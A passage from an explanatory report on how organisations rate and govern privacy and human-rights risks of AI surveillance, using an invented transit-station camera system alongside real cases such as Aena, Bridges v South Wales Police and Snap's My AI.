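The assessor then places each risk on a map with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other. In the stations, someone who steals a guard's phone might see alert clips. The harm to most passengers would be negligible or limited, but a clip showing which station a woman uses every morning could do maximum harm if she is hiding from a violent husband. The assessor should enter these as two risks, because a single rating would either understate the danger to her or overstate it for everyone else.

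NIST multiplies likelihood by impact to rate privacy risk, and the Open University's *Privacy Risk Assessment* gives the same formula as a common way to think about privacy harm. NIST defines likelihood as the chance that an operation on data causes a problem for people. This doesn't require an attacker, so an assessor can also rate the harm to the man whose disability makes him pace.

The difficulty is in how NIST's worksheet estimates impact. It rates the consequences for the organisation in non-compliance, direct expenses, reputation and internal culture from 1 to 10 each, adds the ratings, and multiplies the total by the likelihood. The authority might give a likelihood of 9 to guards driving the homeless woman out, and an impact of 4, the minimum, since she is unlikely to sue or call a newspaper. The risk is then 36. A leaked clip of a politician might have a likelihood of 2 and an impact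 of 27, so it would score 54 and rank higher because the politician can do the authority more damage.

Rating only the distress or loss that people feel can miss violations they don't know about. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a specialist in privacy by design imagines secretly putting a video camera in someone's home. Most people would call that a violation, but a resident who never found out might suffer no distress or loss. By the same logic, the authority could lower the severity rating of the software in the stations by taking down the signs that tell passengers about it.

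### What the likelihood refers to

The vendor promised at most one false alarm for every 10,000 passengers. Suppose a test in the stations finds a rate of 0.5%, which is 50 times higher. With 50,000 passengers a day, the software then wrongly flags 250 people daily, or 91,250 a year. Most of them lose a few minutes or never notice, but suppose one wrong flag in 1,000 ends in detention. The likelihood rating for wrongful detention depends on which event the team rates.

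| Event | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| One passenger's trip through a station ends in wrongful detention | 1 in 200,000 |
| One wrong flag ends in detention | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least one wrongful detention happens on a given day | About 22% |
| At least one happens in a given year | Practically certain, with about 91 expected |

The four rows describe the same software, and an authority that wanted a low rating could choose either of the first two. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that harm can be improbable in any single interaction with an AI system but very probable over a year. They call choosing the interpretation that suits the organisation "risk hacking", and recommend making estimates under several interpretations. For the stations, the authority should at least state the yearly number, because it will have to deal with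 about 91 detained people.

The man who paces runs a much higher risk than the average passenger. If the software flags him 250 times a year and each flag carries the same chance of detention, he has about a 22% chance of being detained within a year.

Dividing a harm into smaller entries can also make it look rare. If the authority had 30 stations and listed detention separately for each, every entry would show about three cases a year, and an assessor could truthfully call each of them unlikely.

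Before launch, the authority has to estimate these rates from little data. Suppose a pilot produces 300 wrong flags and no detentions. Gasiola and colleagues note that someone who treats probability only as observed frequency would then put the likelihood at zero, which gives organisations a reason to collect less data. But if the true rate were one in 1,000, there would still be a 74% chance of seeing no detentions in the pilot. A cautious assessor could use the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the highest rate consistent with the pilot's results at that confidence level. Here it is just under 1%, or about 900 detentions a year. The authority would need a much larger pilot before it could reasonably claim that detention is rare.

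### The human rights scale

Under the UN Guiding Principles, severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (the limits on restoring them to their previous position). A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone.

| Harm in the stations | Scale | Scope | Can the authority undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police or guards detain an innocent passenger | Grave | About 91 people a year | Partly: it can apologise and pay, but a police record may remain |
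| Guards question a wrongly flagged passenger and let him go | Moderate | Up to 250 people a day | Mostly |
| The man who paces gives up the train | Serious: he may lose his job | A few people with similar disabilities | Partly, if he trusts the guards enough to return |
| The homeless woman loses her shelter | Grave in winter | A few people | Not if she comes to harm outside |
| Passengers feel watched | Slight for each | Up to 50,000 people a day | Mostly, by switching the software off |

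Under the principles, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. Likelihood then helps to order harms of similar severity, but it is irrelevant to harm that is already happening. The harm to the homeless woman therefore ranks high even though only two or three people may be in her position, and it would still rank high if the authority thought it only fairly likely that she would leave.

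The principles contain no formula for combining scale, scope and irremediability, so two careful teams could disagree about whether a slight harm to 50,000 people is worse than a serious one to five. The comparison is also relative, so the most severe harm a company finds may still be minor.

### Two faults of scoring

Many organisations number the four levels of severity and likelihood from 1 to 4 and multiply the two scores. A harm with severity 4 and likelihood 1 then scores 4, the same as a harm with severity 2 and likelihood 2. The homeless woman freezing outside would rank equally with guards occasionally delaying a commuter.

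The two harms tie only because of how the levels are numbered. The levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them, so "maximum" is not four times as bad as "negligible". Suppose the authority kept the same judgements about both harms but numbered the levels 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The rare grave harm would then score 1,000 and the other 100. If it used 1, 3, 4 and 5 instead, the scores would be 5 and 9, and the less severe harm would rank first.

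Multiplication makes more sense with real probabilities and a real measure of severity. The standard formula is expected risk:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

The assessor multiplies the probability P(E) of each possible event E by the severity s(E) of its harm, then adds the results. Suppose that each year guards question 9,125 wrongly flagged passengers, one in ten, and detain about 91. Detention is then the larger risk only if it is more than about 100 times as bad as questioning. Nobody knows how many times worse detention is, so the calculation can't establish which risk is larger.

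Even with perfect measurements, expected risk can put an extreme harm in the lowest class if the harm is unlikely enough. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot.

Averaging scores across rights is the other common fault. If the station software scores 4 for liberty and 1 for each of four other rights, its average is 1.6. A system that scored 2 for all five rights would average 2.0 and look worse, though it might never lead to anyone's detention. Adding more rights that score 1 lowers the average further. One 4 and forty-nine 1s average 1.06, so an assessor who considered more rights would produce a more reassuring number.

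### Words or numbers

Mantelero's 2026 note for the European Commission's research ethics team avoids both faults by not using numbers. As Rijo reports, the assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. The rating combines likelihood, which depends on how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach, with severity, which depends on how grave the harm would be and how hard it would be to overcome. The assessor does not average the ratings across rights, so a low risk to freedom of expression does not hide a very high risk to liberty.

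The note is advice for researchers seeking EU funding and is not official guidance on the AI Act, but under its checklist, ethics reviewers should ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one. Mantelero had already set out the same four variables in his 2024 paper and criticized existing scoring methods, including the Canadian government's questionnaire on automated decisions. That questionnaire adds up points for the answers and takes 15% off the total if the department reports enough safeguards. Because the reduction applies to the whole score, good encryption can help offset a risk of discrimination.

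Mantelero told APDCAT that he chose four levels because, with three or five, people would tend to put everything in the middle. He also chose a symmetric scale, which spreads the risk levels more evenly. A symmetric scale does not in itself put severity ahead of likelihood, and whoever designs a table that combines verbal ratings must still decide where a very severe but unlikely harm belongs. An authority that wanted to follow the UN principles would have to add the rule that severity comes first.

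Mantelero's method rates how many people are affected relative to the group the assessor has identified, so the choice of group can change the rating. Exposure is low among all passengers, because very few have a gait that sets off the software. If the assessor instead takes passengers with a movement disorder as the group, exposure is high, because most of them may be affected. The narrower group is appropriate for the right to non-discrimination, because averaging over all passengers hides indirect discrimination.

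Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues take the opposite view on numbers in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*. They come from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and two universities. Their method calculates a separate score for each right from severity and probability. This prevents a high score for one right from being averaged with lower scores for others, but each score still depends on how the calculation handles a rare, grave harm. A bank has some reason to want numbers, since it may have to compare hundreds of systems, but it could sort them by their worst-affected right without multiplying anything.

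Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act allows risk to be quantified, provided that severity comes first. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it does not specify how to combine them, and there is no official method for calculating risk. They infer the priority of severity from the Act's structure. For example, the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, and the ban does not depend on how likely harm is in a given case. If lawmakers had used expected risk alone, an extreme but improbable harm could never have justified a ban.

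In a severity-first approach, the assessor sets a threshold for severity and estimates likelihood only for the harms above it. If the authority instead began with likelihood and dropped everything rarer than one in 1,000 passenger trips, it would discard wrongful detention without considering its severity. Starting with severity also has a weakness, because a threshold for harm to one person would discard the slight discomfort of 50,000 passengers. Gasiola and colleagues recognise that small harms can accumulate, giving the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health a little. The authority could address this weakness by counting scope as part of severity, as the UN principles do.

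Their reading of the Act is an interpretation, and they accept that a very low probability can move a system into a lower class. The EDPB takes a firmer position on DPIAs, noting in the material on its template that a very severe risk may be unacceptable however unlikely it is. This would override some of the results of multiplying severity by likelihood. It would matter most for harms as severe as the homeless woman's death in the cold, even when their probability is small.

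*Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) describes a disagreement between business scholars who think anything is measurable and human rights scholars who are reluctant to put numbers on rights. Lawyers traditionally treat a right as either respected or violated, and on that view a "60% violation" makes no sense. Malgieri and Santos reply that interference with a right is a matter of degree, from ordinary social contact at one end to a violation at the other. A guard who glances at a passenger, one who questions him and one who locks him in a room interfere with his liberty or privacy to different degrees, and an assessor can rank the three interferences without deciding which a court would call violations.

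Malgieri and Santos also criticize rating in words, because many models define severity with terms they consider vague or circular, such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude". Like Mantelero, they accept that assessors have to rely on expert judgment, but they find no detailed guidance on how experts should reach it. In their own framework, the assessor considers both objective facts and how people perceive the interference, and looks at individuals, groups and society. In the stations, this would mean recording how long guards hold people and how humiliating they find it to be stopped in front of colleagues.

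Money would give harms a common unit, and courts sometimes put a price on a right. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. At that rate, 91,250 wrong flags a year would cost €36.5 million. But damages compensate for a wrong that has already happened, and awarding them does not imply that the authority may wrongly flag anyone it is willing to pay. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission said it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money.

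Words are better than numbers for rating severity at the stations. The authority has figures for wrong flags and should publish them, but it has no comparable measure of humiliation or lost shelter, and scoring those harms would make the ratings look more precise than they are. The European Commission's draft FRIA template follows the structure of Article 27, which requires deployers to describe specific risks of harm but prescribes no scale. An authority could therefore use words for severity, numbers for how often harm happens, and a separate entry for each right.

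### Where the benefits go

Suppose the software prevented 500 thefts a year. If the authority weighed this benefit against the harm in a single sum, it could justify 91 wrongful detentions as long as a theft was at least 18% as bad as a detention. But the people spared a theft are mostly not the people detained, and nobody asked the latter whether they accepted the exchange. This is the main reason people object to organisations using scores to trade off rights.

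In the 2026 note and Mantelero's earlier paper, the assessor rates the risk to each right without counting benefits, and weighs competing interests in a later step. A drop in thefts therefore cannot lower the rating for discrimination risk from high to medium. The authority may still decide that the software is justified, but it must state in writing that it accepts a high risk to this right and explain why. The EDPB's template is similar, since the controller weighs benefits in the proportionality test and rates risks to people on a separate scale.

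Gasiola and colleagues consider benefits much earlier. In their reading of the Act, the lawmaker first weighs the harm to rights against the system's purpose, then weighs the remaining risk against what regulation would cost providers, deployers and regulators. The purpose can change the result even if the intrusion stays the same, which is how they explain the medical and safety exceptions to the ban on emotion recognition at work. This is a plausible account of how lawmakers sort whole classes of systems. Letting the transit authority do the same with its own software would be risky, because it could justify almost any use of the cameras as a safety measure.

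*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) also considers risks and benefits together, but without a score. The assessor works through scenarios from the general to the specific, identifies which rights each one promotes or harms, and settles conflicts between them by proportionality. The conclusions are "defeasible", meaning that new facts can overturn them. For example, the authority might conclude that guards may approach a flagged passenger at night, when thefts are common, but reject that conclusion for a passenger they had already wrongly stopped twice. The paper leaves a formal model and algorithms for later work, so for now the approach depends on lawyers who can argue the scenarios well.

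It is safer for the authority to rate the harm before weighing the benefits, because a reader can then see both the harm and the reason for accepting it. If the rating already takes the benefits into account, a passenger who disagrees with the authority about how much preventing theft matters cannot tell how serious it thought his detention was.

### Do assessors agree?

A rating is of limited use if another competent team would rate the same harm differently. There is little direct evidence on whether teams agree, because the available studies mostly examine what practitioners think of a method or whether it helps them find risks.

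In *Understanding practitioner perspectives on using privacy harm categories for privacy risk assessment*, Wairimu, Iwaya and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 privacy practitioners and had them work through a risk assessment exercise using five categories of harm: physical, psychological, financial, reputational and societal. Some participants found the categories informative, while others found them too broad or misleading. Participants had no common definition of privacy harm, and said it was hard to quantify because it varied with the context and the person affected. Wairimu and colleagues still consider the categories a critical addition because they help assessors justify their decisions, but advise prioritising some categories to save time. The sample is too small to show how common each opinion is, and practitioners who find a category useful may still apply it differently.

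*Privy*, a tool from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, helps product teams identify and reduce the privacy risks of AI product ideas. In the *Privy* study (2025), 24 practitioners used versions of the tool, and 13 privacy experts judged their assessments to be of high quality. This is evidence that people without much privacy training can find relevant risks with the right prompts. It is weaker evidence of how well they rate those risks, because two teams can list the same risk and disagree about how bad it is.

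*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) presents a decision tree for rating the effects of very large online platforms on fundamental rights under the EU's Digital Services Act. The assessor answers separate questions about severity, scope, duration and reversibility instead of making one overall judgment, and the tool records the path through the tree. It was developed in three workshops of 4, 11 and 20 experts, who tested it on two scenarios with fictional users. One aim was to show where assessors disagree. Workshops like these can improve a tool but are not designed to measure how often assessors agree. In the stations, two assessors who disagreed about the homeless woman could use the recorded path to see whether they differed on how bad the loss of shelter was or on whether she could find other shelter.

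Assessors are likely to disagree about harm that leaves no visible trace. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) analysed 369 privacy incidents reported by members of the public and found that most of the harms consisted of fear and a loss of psychological safety rather than tangible loss. Assessors who look for lost money or injuries would give many of these incidents very low severity ratings. Regulators also differ. According to an overview by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, most authorities take a broad view that includes intangible harm, with the US Federal Trade Commission as an exception. The overview adds that even a harm that everyone has identified can be difficult to quantify robustly.

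To measure agreement, two teams would separately rate the same harms from the same description of the station software, then count the matches and correct for chance. If each team rated 70% of the harms "medium" and 10% at each of the other three levels, they would match on 52% of them by chance. If they actually matched on 70%, they would be only 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is a Cohen's kappa of 0.38. The transit authority could do a rough version in an afternoon, and the harms on which the teams differed by two or more levels would be the ones to discuss before anyone approved the ratings.

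## Who is consulted, who decides and who checks

Suppose the transit authority has finished its ratings and two risks are still high: guards may detain innocent passengers, and the homeless woman may lose her shelter. Someone with the power to stop the project must now decide whether it goes ahead. How good that decision is depends partly on whom the authority has consulted and whether anyone outside it can check its work.

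### Consultation

| Procedure | Whom the organisation should consult | If it consults nobody |
|---|---|---|
| DPIA | The people whose data it processes, or their representatives, "where appropriate" | It should record the reason |
| FRIA | Representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, if it chooses to | Nothing happens, because the suggestion is in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duty |
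| HRIA | Everyone the project may harm, whether or not they appear in its data | It falls short of the UN Guiding Principles, which in most countries nobody enforces |

Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires controllers to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". Under the regulators' 2017 guidelines, a controller may have good reason not to consult, for instance if doing so would reveal confidential business plans or take disproportionate effort. A controller that goes against the views it has heard should explain why. The EDPB's template has a separate field for consultation, where the controller reports what people said or why it did not ask them.

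The transit authority could easily find a reason not to consult its passengers, since they are strangers who pass through in minutes. But Article 35(9) of the GDPR also provides for consulting representatives, and a disability organisation, a homelessness charity and the guards' trade union are all easy to reach. The protester who stays at home is harder to include, because the article covers only people whose data are processed.

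Outsiders rarely see a DPIA, so it is difficult to establish how often controllers consult. Published HRIAs, such as Telia's, contain the best-documented consultations, but they are a selective sample.

Sometimes the people affected by a system cannot comment on it because they do not know it exists. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, describe RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Its scores inform decisions on parole and temporary release. For years the authorities did not tell prisoners how the assessment worked or what consequences it could have.

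Consultation helps most when people know something the assessors cannot find in documents. Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel, for example, heard people's fears about radio tags. A homelessness charity would know which entrance people sleep beside, and a guard might mention the private group chat.

Critics worry that consultation can lend a project legitimacy without giving those consulted any influence over it. For example, the authority might sign its contract in March and invite seven organisations to a meeting in May. If all seven object to scoring people for pacing, the authority can still list their names in the DPIA, change nothing, and tell a newspaper that it consulted widely. The organisations would then have done better to stay away, because their attendance helps justify software they opposed.

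Russo Botero and Scott set conditions meant to prevent this. The organisation should address the concerns people raise and explain its decisions. Halting or refusing deployment must remain possible if the system crosses a red line or the organisation cannot justify the interference with rights. They also want funding for participation. Without it, a charity with three employees cannot study a 64-page template for every public body in its city.

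The authority would still make the decision under these conditions, which only require that stopping is a real option. This responds to an objection someone might raise, that the conditions give a few organisations power over a service that 50,000 people use every day. An outsider can partly check whether stopping is a real option by comparing the dates of the consultation and the contract.

### Independence

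Employees and outside consultants both depend on the organisation they assess. A consultant who advises against the software may not get the next commission.

Under the GDPR, a controller that has a data protection officer must seek the officer's advice on a DPIA. The controller may not tell the officer what to conclude or dismiss them for doing the job. The officer cannot block the processing, but the EDPB wants the DPIA template to include the officer's advice and what the controller did about it, so there is a written record if a manager ignores the advice.

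ENNHRI, a network of nearly 50 national human rights institutions in Europe, warns against leaving fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) to data protection officers alone for the sake of efficiency, because the AI Act covers many rights besides data protection. If a small public body has nobody else, the officer should at least bring in a rights specialist for harms beyond data protection, such as detention.

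Companies that commission human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) mostly hire outside consultants, but this does not guarantee that every step is independent. In Sri Lanka, for example, Facebook's staff ran the focus groups, so users had to criticise the company in front of its employees. The Danish Institute's steering group leaves the report to the assessors, which protects the independence of the conclusions more than that of the interviews.

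ENNHRI also points to public bodies that already have some independence. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, designated authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand documentation about high-risk systems and ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. At least 15 of ENNHRI's members had been designated when it wrote. ENNHRI has an interest in recommending its own members, but few other bodies combine legal powers with human rights expertise.

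Audits of RisCanvi show how hard it is for auditors to have both access and independence. The Catalan Department of Justice commissioned an outside audit in 2023, about 14 years after the system was introduced. In 2024 the Eticas Foundation published an "adversarial" audit, one carried out without the operator's cooperation. Auditors who don't work for the operator usually have only limited samples. Even so, the external assessments reviewed by Russo Botero and Scott found that RisCanvi tended to overstate the risk of reoffending, and that its errors disproportionately affected prisoners with mental health or addiction problems.

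### Four possible decisions

The EDPB's template ends with a choice of four outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies | How it might arise in the stations |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | The risks are unacceptable, or the processing fails a required test | Extra guards would prevent as many thefts, so the authority abandons the software |
| Consultation | The residual risk is high and the controller does not want to give up, or national law requires consultation | Guards would still detain innocent people, but the authority wants to go ahead |
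| Approved | The residual risk is acceptable | The authority buys software that only detects a person on the tracks |
| Conditionally approved | The processing may start once the controller has met specific conditions | The vendor must first remove pacing from the score |

A responsible official, such as the managing director, must formally approve the DPIA, which makes it harder for senior managers to claim later that they knew nothing. However, the EDPB makes the justification of the decision optional, and the decision section has no line for who will confirm that the conditions have been met. The authority should justify its decision and add that line. Otherwise it could approve the software on condition that the vendor removes pacing, then launch on the planned date without checking that the vendor has done so.

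Organisations sometimes reject a system. ENNHRI cites an assessment in Rotterdam that concluded the city should not use a fraud detection system because of doubts about whether it could be transparent and lawful enough.

### Prior consultation

If the controller cannot reduce a high risk, Article 36 of the GDPR requires it to consult the supervisory authority before processing begins. Rijo explains that the regulator then has eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more in a complex case. The regulator can also use its other powers, including banning the processing. Some replies become public, such as *Consulta Previa (Art. 36 RGPD)*, a 12-page answer from Spain's regulator, the AEPD.

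The controller rates its own residual risk, which is a weakness. If the transit authority promises to train its guards and lowers the rating for wrongful detention from high to medium, it no longer has to consult anyone. The authority may sincerely believe in the training, but a regulator that doesn't know about the project cannot challenge the rating. The football club FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low in its DPIA and was still fined under Article 35, according to Rijo. Fines may discourage optimistic ratings, but they usually come after people have been subject to the system for some time.

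A company that commissions an HRIA has no regulator to consult. Its managers receive recommendations and can change the product, restrict its sale or withdraw it. Suppose the vendor of the station software learns that its customers' guards are detaining passengers with disabilities. If the software is the cause, the vendor could correct the score. If the guards are the cause, it could sell only to operators that limit what guards may do after an alert. If a government wants the alerts in order to follow protesters, the vendor could leave that market. The managers who choose among these options usually also answer for revenue, which makes restricting sales or leaving a market unattractive.

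The decision can also come before the assessment, as it did at Telia, whose HRIAs could at most affect how it sold its subsidiaries.

### Publication

Neither the GDPR nor its regulators require controllers to publish a DPIA. The EDPB says publication may be good practice and includes a box for it in the template, but advises controllers to leave out sensitive information, such as security details. The AI Act requires public bodies to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the FRIA's findings, but entries for policing and migration are not public.

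ENNHRI wants deployers to publish the fullest possible version of each FRIA in a public register, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets and national security. It argues that people who do not know the findings cannot tell whether the system has harmed them, and so cannot complain effectively. However, staff may write more cautiously if they expect a journalist to read their doubts. For the stations, the authority could publish everything except details that would help a thief, such as blind spots in the cameras' coverage.

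Requests for unpublished assessments can fail even while the organisation is introducing the system. In June 2022 the Fundación Éticas asked the Spanish airport operator Aena for its assessment of a facial recognition system for passengers, according to a decision by Spain's transparency council (Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG*, 2023). Another of the council's decisions concerns a person who asked for the same document that August. Aena refused that request because it was still preparing the assessment, although it was already introducing the system.

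### Regulators and fines

The airport case went further and led to a fine. Éticas and a passenger complained to the regulator in March 2023, according to PPC Land's *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures*. The figure in that headline is wrong, as the official gazette puts the fine for breaching Article 35 at €10,043,002 (BOE (2026)). Because that is slightly above the GDPR's fixed ceiling of €10 million, the regulator must have used the alternative ceiling of 2% of worldwide turnover.

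The AEPD also ordered Aena to suspend all biometric processing, an order that may well matter more than the fine to a company of Aena's size. The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025) reports that the scanners had been in use at security, boarding gates and luggage drop-off in eight airports. The suspension lasts until Aena completes a proper assessment, according to Andalucia Today's *Spanish airport authority fined €10 million for using facial recognition scanners* (2025).

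Aena (2025) disputes the decision and said it would go to court. It says that it did the assessments before the programmes began, that the regulator is punishing it over a formal obligation, that passengers gave informed consent and that no data leaked. Consent and the absence of a leak would matter if the complaint were about coercion or a breach. But a DPIA also has to establish whether the processing is necessary, and a passenger's consent does not show that an ordinary boarding pass would be inadequate.

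A DPIA can fail by leaving people out. Hunton's *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR* reports that the AEPD fined Mercadona over facial recognition in its shops and found that the company's DPIA had ignored the risks to employees. The fine covered several breaches, so it does not show how much this omission alone would have cost. The transit authority could easily make the same mistake with its guards and cleaners, who pass the cameras more often than any passenger.

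*The Many Shades of Impact Assessments* (Dewitte, 2024) reviewed 177 decisions on data protection by design from 26 supervisory authorities, up to the end of 2023. In the largest group, the authority criticised a missing or inadequate risk assessment. Poland's regulator, for example, reprimanded a waste company that had printed a list of the addresses of people in Covid-19 quarantine without considering human error. The review covers only cases that regulators took up, so it cannot show how common poor assessments are.

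Regulators can also step in before a system starts. AEPD (2026) describes warnings to two town councils that were planning video surveillance with AI. One project included facial detection or recognition. The other would have let staff search for people by clothing, hair, sex or age group, even starting from a photograph. The AEPD told the councils that the availability of a technology does not justify using it, and that they should consider data protection when deciding what to buy and how to configure it. This is the real case closest to the invented stations. A warning at this stage burdens a council far less than a later suspension, but the regulator can issue one only if it knows about the project.

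### Bridges v South Wales Police

Anyone who believes a public body assessed a system badly may also be able to go to court. The leading British case is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales* (2020), about live facial recognition. South Wales Police took faces from a camera feed, compared them with a watchlist, and deleted the images that did not match. They scanned Ed Bridges while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest against the arms trade, according to the New Law Journal (2020). He sued with the support of the civil rights group Liberty.

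Bridges lost in the lower court, which found that the police had done enough and that their DPIA "just about passed muster", in the words of Panopticon's *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*. On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds (GDPR.Report, *Facial recognition technology used unlawfully by South Wales Police, court rules*, 2020). The court found that there was no clear guidance on where the police could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist, that they had not taken reasonable steps to check it for racial or gender bias, and that the DPIA was deficient.

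The police had done a DPIA that discussed privacy, but they wrongly assumed that they were not infringing the right to private life. The appeal judges held that the rules left individual officers too much discretion, which made the interference unlawful. The DPIA had therefore misjudged the risk to people's rights and contained no measures to deal with it. The two courts reached different conclusions about the DPIA largely because they interpreted the underlying law differently.

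The law firm Gowling WLG's *Facial recognition R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) concludes from the case that a DPIA for facial recognition should assume the technology is likely to infringe privacy. The transit authority would repeat the error in that case if it wrote that its software does not affect privacy because it identifies nobody.

The court held that the police's use of facial recognition had been proportionate, so the force could resume once it had corrected the guidance, the bias checks and the DPIA. South Wales Police did not appeal and later went back to using the technology. In 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, issued national guidance on watchlists and locations.

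The ICO (2020) welcomed the judgment as a useful step, but said that public trust required a clear legal framework. In December 2025, the Home Office was still consulting on what that framework should be. Bridges won his case and the police changed their rules and documents, but people in Cardiff can still encounter the cameras.

### Unpublished assessments in the United States

The E-Government Act, which made PIAs compulsory for US federal agencies, also expects them to publish the results where practicable. EPIC (2024), an advocacy group that has repeatedly sued agencies over missing PIAs, describes a much patchier record:

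- In 2012 the FBI told a Senate subcommittee that it planned an updated PIA on facial recognition. EPIC sued for its unpublished assessments in 2015 and received hundreds of pages, but no PIA for facial recognition, drones or licence plate readers.
- The immigration agency ICE ran an electronic monitoring programme for nearly 20 years without a PIA of its own. It relied on one for an older system, while adding ankle monitors and a phone app with facial recognition.
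- The Postal Service publishes a list of its assessments, and anyone who wants to read one has to file a records request.

A problem similar to the ICE case could arise if the transit authority describes its new software as an upgrade to existing cameras. EPIC selected these examples to support its argument, so they do not show what share of PIAs are missing. But a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, also found weak accountability. Only half of the 24 agencies said they could regularly hold staff accountable for a late PIA.

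EPIC sued a presidential commission on election integrity in 2017 and eventually secured the deletion of voters' personal data that the commission had collected without a PIA. But courts have mostly held that EPIC lacks standing, the legal right to bring such a case.

Published PIAs have been more useful to EPIC than lawsuits over missing ones. ICE's 2020 PIA on facial recognition listed the kinds of sources its agents could search and mentioned training materials. EPIC used those details to write a precise records request, and after more litigation it obtained thousands of pages. Many PIAs do not name the vendor, so readers cannot look up how accurate its product is.

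EPIC wants a single searchable database of PIAs and a rule that bars agencies from switching on a system without one. Ontario similarly required a PIA before Cabinet approval in 1998. The transit authority could include an equivalent clause in its contract, withholding all payment from the vendor until the authority has signed and published the assessment.

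## Reassessing when the technology changes

An assessment describes the system as it is on the day the authority signs the document. If the station cameras go live in January, by December the vendor may have sent 40 updates and the guards will have found unplanned uses for the cameras. The published assessment will then describe software that is no longer running.

Waiting until the uses are clear would make the assessment harder to act on. Before launch, nobody knows what guards will do with the alerts, but the authority can still easily buy a different product. A year later it knows much more about the harm, but it also has a contract, trained staff and managers who have defended the purchase in public. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Since no single date is right, practitioners repeat the assessment in whole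 or in part. Their methods differ mainly in what prompts a repeat and how much work it involves.

### What changes after approval

The dilemma is harder to resolve for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks their developers never specifically planned, and for AI agents, which act through tools such as search, email or a database. If the vendor replaces its scoring program with a general-purpose model in the autumn and adds an agent that handles the alerts, much of the assessment would no longer hold, even though the cameras are the same.

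| What changes | Before | After | What the authority has to reassess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The software flags certain movements | Guards can ask anything about the footage, such as who has sat by the lockers since six | Purpose, necessity and proportionality |
| Memory | Each alert stands alone | The agent keeps notes on people from earlier alerts | The list of data and the storage periods |
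| Access | A clip goes to one guard | The agent can open travel-card records and message the police | The data-flow map and the risk that staff identify someone |
| Oversight | A guard watches the clip and decides | The guard reads the agent's summary and may skip the clip | Whether a person still checks anything |

The agent's notes could undo an earlier safeguard. The authority may delete the moving outlines after an hour, but a note such as "paces on platform 2, harmless" would stay. The note may spare the man some questioning, but it also hints at his disability.

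*Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026) summarises talks on AI agents at a recent meeting of the Global Network Initiative, a membership organisation that works on technology, privacy and free expression. Marlena Wisniak of ECNL explained that agents draw inferences, share data across services and delegate tasks to other agents. Someone who consents at the outset may therefore not have agreed to what an agent does later, and may struggle to find out about it or contest it.

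ECNL's work on agents cites research in which language models inferred location, income and sex from anonymised Reddit profiles with up to 85% accuracy. That was the best result, and it came from text people had written themselves, so it doesn't show how well an agent could profile passengers from video. Memory is a concern whatever the accuracy, because an agent can act on a wrong guess and base later guesses on it. ECNL therefore wants organisations to repeat due diligence for as long as they develop or use an agent. This recommendation follows from how agents work, but it doesn't explain how an organisation with one data protection officer should carry it out.

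### Versions and triggers

The simplest answer is to keep the assessment in dated versions and decide in advance which events require a new one. The GDPR sets a minimum in Article 35(11), under which the controller must, where necessary, review the processing against its DPIA at least when the risk changes. The difficulty is that a controller may not notice that the risk has changed until it has done the review. Staff need triggers they can recognise without judging the risk, for example:

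- the vendor changes the model or the behaviours that raise the score;
- the system gains access to another database, or someone new receives its output;
- guards or managers use it for a purpose that the assessment does not list;
- the authority or the vendor removes a safeguard;
- wrong flags rise above a set limit;
- a complaint describes a harm that the assessment missed;
- a year passes without any of these events.

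A numerical limit needs a fixed point of comparison. If the authority reviews only updates that raise wrong flags by more than 20% over the previous version, eight updates in a row could each raise them by 10% without triggering a review, and wrong flags would climb from 250 a day to about 536. If the authority instead compares each update with the last version it assessed, the second update triggers a review, because wrong flags are by then 21% higher.

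Triggers also fail if nobody tells the authority about the change. A vendor that runs its model on its own servers can replace it overnight, and the alerts on the guards' phones will look the same. The contract should require notice of changes and let the authority keep the old version until it finishes its review.

### Snap's My AI

One well-documented DPIA that went through multiple versions is Snap's assessment of My AI, an OpenAI-powered chatbot in its messaging app Snapchat. *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), from the UK regulator, the ICO, describes the case. Snap first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023.

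| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Snap completes its first DPIA |
| 27 February | My AI launches for paying subscribers |
| 13 April | Second version of the DPIA |
| 19 April | All UK users get My AI |
| 19 May | Third version; the ICO formally demands every version |
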